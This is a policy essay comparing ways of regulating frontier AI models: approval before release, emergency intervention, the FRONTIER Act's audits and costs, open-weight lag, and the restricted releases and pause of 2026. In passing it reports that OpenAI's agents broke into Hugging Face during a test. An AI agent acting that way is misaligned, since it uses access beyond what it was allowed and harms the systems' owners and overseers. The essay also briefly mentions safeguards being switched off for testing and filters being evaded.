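An aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets detailed safety standards before the design can enter service. The agency can also ground a design later, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had approved that aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, so the reliability of an approval depends on how independent the checkers are.

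The comparison with aviation has other limits. Aviation standards draw on decades of accidents, and no comparable standard exists for how much a model may help someone make a pathogen. An aircraft design can also stay in service for decades, whereas a leading laboratory now releases a new model about every seven weeks. Unlike an aircraft that has not yet flown, a model can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a system of approval would need to cover internal use as well.

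Under one option in Anthropic's detailed proposal, a developer would not need permission for each release, but an agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence, or had too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant catastrophic risk despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. This is closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft than to its approval of new designs.

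The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts this with OpenAI's June proposal, under which the evaluator could not block a release.

The most serious objection to universal approval is its cost. In the earlier example, each day of delay costs $2 million, so a 20-day review would cost $40 million per release. If the average model had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, even a perfect review would prevent only $10 million of expected harm. If the possible harm were $100 billion, the same review would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. The case for universal approval therefore rests mainly on disasters far larger than the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion minimum, such as a pandemic. Many cyberattacks would not be that large.

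A short deadline for officials to object would limit the delay, particularly if developers could release a model once the deadline passed without an objection. Officials might also favor companies they like. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to seek its remedies in court, act only on the listed violations, and treat equally capable models alike. These are good protections, but an agency that cannot act on its own assessment of risk would depend heavily on the evaluator's judgment.

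### Emergency intervention

Under a system of emergency intervention, most releases would go ahead without a government decision. Officials would not have to review many safe models to find a dangerous one, and they could respond to risks that nobody predicted before release. They could also intervene in a developer's internal use of a model, which an approval rule limited to releases would not cover.

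But the government may notice the danger too late. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the FRONTIER Act would let officials see a lot but act only on large events. Correction orders would address much of that objection, because officials could deal with smaller faults earlier.

Neither correction orders nor emergency orders could recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The case for a compulsory review before release is therefore much stronger for the most capable open-weight models, even if Congress relies on emergency powers for models that stay on a developer's servers.

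Other lawmakers would base the power to intervene on capability. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Officials could act earlier than under a rule that requires imminent danger, but they could also shut down a well-protected model that is very unlikely to cause harm.

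## Whether narrow scope protects general access

Supporters of narrow audit laws argue that if the government checks a few large companies closely, everyone else can use and build AI without asking permission. The argument has four premises:

- The most dangerous abilities appear first at a few developers.
- A law can identify those developers.
- Duties on them leave other developers and users free.
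- Broader rules would burden many people who pose little risk.

Even if all four are true, the public can still lose access, because a developer can choose to withhold a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in April 2026, when no law required it.

### Who makes the argument

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, describes it as covering only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". He argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that this would let smaller companies spend their time on new technology rather than federal paperwork. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the bill would impose no duties on companies outside the frontier, which make up the vast majority of the industry.

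OpenAI, which the bill would cover, makes much the same case. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, it asks Congress to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups, researchers and companies that build on frontier models. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, adds in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

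OpenAI's support for audits grew during the year. The blueprint proposed that large developers hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. In September the company endorsed California's bills on independent assessors and AI auditors, and Lehane acknowledged that it had previously declined to endorse some of the bills on its list. A week later it backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. The blueprint had already proposed one, but OpenAI was now supporting a particular bill.

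Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less willing to let the government decide on releases. In June he planned to lobby Congress for more federal testing money and against requiring developers to get approval before release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). By late July he supported legislation to slow AI development (Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026)). These positions are compatible if the government can slow development in an emergency and companies otherwise decide what to release. That arrangement also suits a company that sells access to its models, because an audit that cannot delay a release costs it relatively little.

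### Four kinds of access

"Access" covers several freedoms, and a law can protect one while doing nothing for another.

| Kind of access | Duties under the FRONTIER Act | What could still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The public's use of the best models | None for users | The developer delays, filters or withholds a model |
| Small firms' freedom to build | None for a firm that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations | Higher prices, loss of a model they build on, customers who want a certificate |
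| Researchers' use | None for users | Filters on biology and security questions, too few places in trusted access programs |
| Open-weight release | Depends on the developer's tier | An assessor who distrusts safeguards that users can remove |

Narrow scope helps a small firm most when it trains its own model, because the firm can work without an auditor, a framework or a lawyer. It gives less protection to a firm that builds on someone else's model, which the developer can withdraw. Suppose three people sell a contract-reading tool that runs on a model from Elm, the invented developer from earlier sections. The law places no requirements on them, but if Elm withdraws the model for a month, they have nothing to sell until they can adapt the tool to another model.

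Researchers are in a similar position. A university virologist has no duties under the bill, but much of the virologist's work resembles what filters are meant to block. If Elm tightens its filters to satisfy an assessor, the virologist will be among the first to notice.

### How long the leaders stay ahead

The most dangerous abilities seem to appear first at a few companies. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI, the British testing institute, had observed. But open-weight developers follow within months. Evaluators measure the lag by finding when the best closed models first had the same ability as a leading open-weight model.

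Epoch AI, a research group, publishes two of the measures below, one of them in its list of findings, *Open-weight models*. The others come from the US testing office (CAISI, 2026) and its British counterpart. GLM is a series of open-weight models from Z.ai, a Chinese company.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
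| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so the October figure does not show that the lag has grown since July. UK AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, which suggests the lag was shrinking. All of these measures start from a closed model's release, but a developer may use a model internally for months before that. The time between an ability's first appearance and its spread may therefore be longer than the table implies.

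Test scores can also make the gap look larger than it is for an attacker. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at hacking than the newest frontier models, although Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes its performance as frontier-level. According to TechInformed, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an attacker using the public versions would have to get past. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

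If open-weight models lag covered models by about six months, a yearly audit can come too late. A covered model could gain a dangerous ability the day after one audit ends, and an open-weight model may have the same ability six months before the next. At the next audit, the auditor can still examine how the company behaved but can't keep the ability from spreading. An assessment before release or an evaluator inside the company would catch the ability much earlier.

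Narrow rules can still help. A six-month head start is long enough to repair a browser and send the update to its users, but much too short to replace a cryptographic method. An audit that improves a company's security can also protect the head start, since a thief who copies the weights eliminates it.

The law needs another safeguard once the head start runs out. One option is to guard the physical steps an attack requires. AB 1864, which the California legislature passed in 2026, would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, and it doesn't restrict anyone's access to a model. OpenAI endorsed this bill too.

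### Whether the law can find them

Compute thresholds miss powerful but efficient models, and revenue tests also leave out some open-weight developers. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, although investors valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so those duties would not apply to Z.ai even if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

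Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it kept doubling, it would reach $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, so California's heavier duties could not apply before 2029. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier has a much lower revenue threshold of $50 million over three years, which Z.ai has already passed. Whether the bill would cover Z.ai depends on the company's compute and spending.

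The gap in the state laws benefits people who want to download strong models, but it is a problem if the laws are meant to examine every developer whose models have the most dangerous abilities. Foreign developers add a problem that no threshold can solve, because a US regulator can fine a company's American business but cannot retrieve copies of its weights from computers around the world.

### What the duties cost, and who pays

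The cost of an audit is still largely guesswork. Anthropic's share of its agreement with Accenture, about $200 million a year, is a rough upper bound, because the agreement covers embedded evaluation, which takes far more work than a yearly compliance audit.

Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The evaluation program would cost about 0.3 percent of that. If the company passed the whole cost on to customers in proportion to what they pay, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by about six cents.

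A fixed fee would take a larger share of a smaller covered company's revenue. Alder, the invented start-up from the discussion of coverage, earned $400 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI in the same period. A $5 million compliance audit would take 3.8 percent of Alder's average yearly revenue, but less than 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $65 billion a year. The fee would still be only half a percent of Alder's yearly AI spending, so it is unlikely to decide whether Alder survives. Staff time and legal advice could cost more than the auditor.

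Competition also limits how much of this reaches customers. In spring 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged about $0.44 per million tokens that a customer sent to its open-weight V4-Pro model and $0.87 per million that it produced, R&D World reports. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. A job that sends 10 million tokens and gets 2 million back would cost

10 × $0.44 + 2 × $0.87 = $6.14

with the first model and $110 with the second. Customers already pay about 18 times as much for the better model, so many of them must value the difference highly. A compliance charge of a few cents would hardly change their choice.

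Delay is a more serious cost. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a developer recovers much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on sale, before rivals catch up and prices fall. At the $2 million a day assumed in the previous section, a three-day delay costs more than Alder's whole audit. The FRONTIER Act's routine audits would not delay a release, so they would be far cheaper than requiring approval before release.

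### Audits as a barrier to entry

Fatima Faisal Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the protection for small firms in OpenAI's blueprint "asserted rather than engineered". Khan compares the audit to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier, and argues that the audit's effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold for compliance audits high enough that developers can afford them, since a developer needs one only after spending $1 billion in three years. It handles payment less well, because each developer hires its own auditor. Khan asks why the government doesn't do the assessments itself when there are only about five frontier laboratories. The June draft of the federal bill would have given CAISI about $100 million a year. If five developers split that cost equally, each would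 pay $20 million. A levy based on revenue would burden a newcomer like Alder less.

A company that the law exempts may face a barrier too. Ball expects that large corporations would avoid uncertified laboratories and that these laboratories would struggle to get insurance. He sees this as a useful incentive, and it is one for frontier developers. But a hospital might start asking every AI supplier for the same certificate. A ten-person firm with a small model for reading X-rays would not have one, because it has never needed an assessment, and it might not find an assessor with time to do one. It would then lose the sale even though the law exempts it.

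Congress could reduce this risk cheaply by having the Commerce Department explain in plain terms what a certificate covers. A hospital would then know that an assessment of bioweapons risk does not measure whether a model reads X-rays correctly. The department could also offer a short form for small developers to declare that they are far below the thresholds.

### The charge of regulatory capture

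Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out startups and open models. He also thinks a new agency would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge after Anthropic publicized a cyberattack that used AI. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he told a senator who had expressed alarm, according to Fortune.

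Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, makes a different case against new rules. In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z, he says that governments are rushing to regulate a technology they do not yet understand. He believes that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks, and that open source has historically sped up innovation. Existing law does make hacking and murder crimes, but it works mainly by punishing people afterward, which helps little if the harm is an epidemic.

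Amodei defended Anthropic's approach in August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn reports that he pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training cost and capability. The text of the FRONTIER Act supports him, because its costs fall most heavily on the largest companies, and a developer that wanted to crush small rivals would be unlikely to ask for a law that exempts them.

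Regulatory capture is more likely when a law is implemented than when it is written. The blueprint would have CAISI develop its measurements with the companies it measures. Khan warns that whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral. Elm, for example, could persuade officials to adopt tests that suit its own filters, and a rival with a different design would then have to rebuild its filters to pass. The government needs the laboratories' expertise, but it can publish draft methods, invite smaller developers to comment and keep the final decision for itself.

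Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow food safety rules. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about an industry with about five leading companies, where losing one entrant would matter a great deal. As Amodei acknowledges, the cost of compute already concentrates economic power in AI, so audits would add at most a little to a large existing barrier.

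### The case for open weights

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in July that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, and organized a letter supporting open models, which OpenAI signed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available AI as protection against a future that a few companies and governments control. Lehane notes that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than on frontier capability, and suit customers who must keep their data on their own machines.

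These arguments are stronger than the commercial interests behind them might suggest. Nvidia, for example, gains when more companies need chips. Nobody else can switch off a downloaded model, so a hospital or foreign government that depends on one does not have to worry that the US government or an AI company will cut off its access. Researchers can also study the model's weights directly. But a model that cannot be withdrawn is dangerous if it turns out to be good at designing weapons.

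Narrow scope protects most open-weight releases today, because small models fall far below the thresholds, but it protects the largest ones much less. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO can give Elm credit for the filters, identity checks and monitoring around a model on Elm's servers. If Elm published the weights, users could remove the filters and Elm could no longer see how anyone used the model. An honest assessor would often have to judge the open release inadequate, even though the bill treats open and hosted releases alike.

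That may be the right result for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. But it would leave the strongest open-weight releases to smaller or foreign companies, which an IVO does not examine. Khan points out a related gap in OpenAI's blueprint, where incident reporting in effect exempts open models because a developer cannot report misuse it cannot observe.

Amodei has called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China build open-weight models, without supporting a blanket ban. Controls on distillation could affect ordinary customers. To stop a rival from training on its models' outputs, a developer has to watch for unusual use or limit how much each customer can ask. A university group running a large experiment can look much like a rival.

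### Broader rules and later expansion

Narrow scope looks best when compared with rules that apply to every use of AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on use can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so, because compliance costs discourage businesses from adopting AI. If 10,000 businesses each had to spend $20,000 on an assessment, they would pay $200 million in total, 40 times what five frontier developers would pay at $1 million each. Most of those assessments would find nothing that could cause a catastrophe.

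This comparison supports narrow rules against catastrophe. Broader rules may still be useful, because people also need protection from fraud, discrimination and faulty medical advice, all of which small companies can cause. A narrow audit law leaves these harms to other laws.

A narrow law can also expand later. California required disclosure in 2025, Illinois added audits in 2026, and the new California bill AB 1 would add embedded evaluators and lower the compute threshold tenfold. So far, the laws in force have added duties for the same few companies rather than covering many more. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to vote to cover smaller developers.

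As capabilities spread, lawmakers will nevertheless face pressure to expand the audit requirements. If a small company's model can do next year what only Mythos could do in April 2026, they will have to cover the small company, accept the risk or find another defense. Whether small developers stay exempt therefore depends on the other defenses, so anyone who wants to protect access for small firms has good reason to support DNA screening and faster software repairs.

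### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber went only to approved security partners. OpenAI also restricted GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns. Small firms that could use ordinary Claude and ChatGPT models without permission could not use any of these three.

The companies had a good reason to limit access. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, used Mythos to find 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than its team expected from human testers. If criminals had received the model on the same day, they could have started a similar search before anyone made repairs. Anthropic's partners included Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose products reach billions of people, so the repairs also benefited many people outside the program.

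But the selection favored organizations that were already powerful. A volunteer who maintains a small program used by thousands of hospitals may need Mythos more than Apple does, but is far less likely to get it. GPT-Rosalind raises the same problem for biologists at small universities. A trusted access program could publish its criteria, explain refusals and reserve places for such people. Audits could check whether the developer applies those criteria fairly, but the FRONTIER Act's audits would not have to check this because they concern catastrophic risk.

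In June the government's export controls cut off foreign users from both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies, apparently at the government's request. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained to Fortune (2026) of "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

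Users abroad learned that an American promise of general access gives them little protection. Kahn reports that the British government began to study what losing access to top models would cost its economy. A small British firm is exempt from the FRONTIER Act's duties, but it has no right to keep using the American model its business depends on.

### Anthropic's November pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced two delays that some news reports combined. One postponed the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January and does not affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The other delay matters more for access. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that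 more capable models need (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The public therefore keeps the Claude models it has but must wait for better ones. Amodei gave no end date for the release pause, and the quoted passage does not specify how good the classifiers must become. Outside evaluators already had nearly the same access as employees when the pause was announced, so outside scrutiny does not automatically lead to a wider release.

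Investors did not push hard for one either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders will force the company to hurry.

Amodei also wants legislation that could restrict access further. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law could apply to only five companies and still determine which models hundreds of millions of people can use.

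### Whether audits would widen access

Ball makes the best case that audit requirements would protect general access. When the government restricted Fable and GPT-5.6, nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission for a general release, including, in Ball's account, the officials in charge. An official without a standard will keep refusing, because refusing is the safe answer. Audits against a known standard would give the official, the developer and its insurers a reason to agree to a release.

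OpenAI's Astra offers some support for this. OpenAI had rated the model Critical and put it through the voluntary federal review before releasing it in September. Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The case shows that a dangerous model can be released after outside review, but not that the review made the release possible. The review was also not the kind of audit the FRONTIER Act describes.

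Audits could also make restrictions last. Under the bill's standard, a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer can meet that standard by giving the model to fewer people. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, as in the earlier example, and Elm has three ways to release a new model.

| Release | Yearly benefit | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Result |
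|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, with present filters | $20 billion | 0.3% | $30 billion | Fails |
| To 50 partners | $2 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion | Passes |
| To everyone, with better filters | $20 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion | Passes |

Elm could release the model to its 50 partners, pass the assessment and never release it more widely. Society would gain $1 billion a year, net of the expected loss. If Elm improved its filters and released the model to everyone, the gain would be $10 billion, but the bill would not require Elm to do this. The assessor would have little reason to suggest it either, having the same incentive as an official to be cautious.

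Commercial pressure works against restricting access permanently. Ball observes that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve 100 companies. A developer also needs many users to improve its safeguards, because small programs with trusted partners reveal far fewer of the harmless questions a filter blocks and the tricks that get past it.

The spread of open-weight models also weakens the case for a restriction over time. If an open model catches up with Mythos after about seven months, an attacker no longer needs Mythos, and Anthropic's restriction mainly affects people who follow the rules. A filtered version of the closed model may then be safer than the open model those people would otherwise download. The restriction still makes sense for any ability the open model lacks, so an assessor would have to compare the two models' abilities before recommending a wider release.

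Congress could use the audit rules to require a developer that restricts a model for safety reasons to state what safeguard would allow a general release and how it will test that safeguard. Every six months, the assessor would report on progress toward the safeguard and on whether open-weight models had caught up. For the November pause, Anthropic would have to publish a target for its classifiers, such as the number of hours they must withstand skilled attackers, and an outside assessor would judge whether they had met it. Anthropic could still wait longer, but it would have to explain why.
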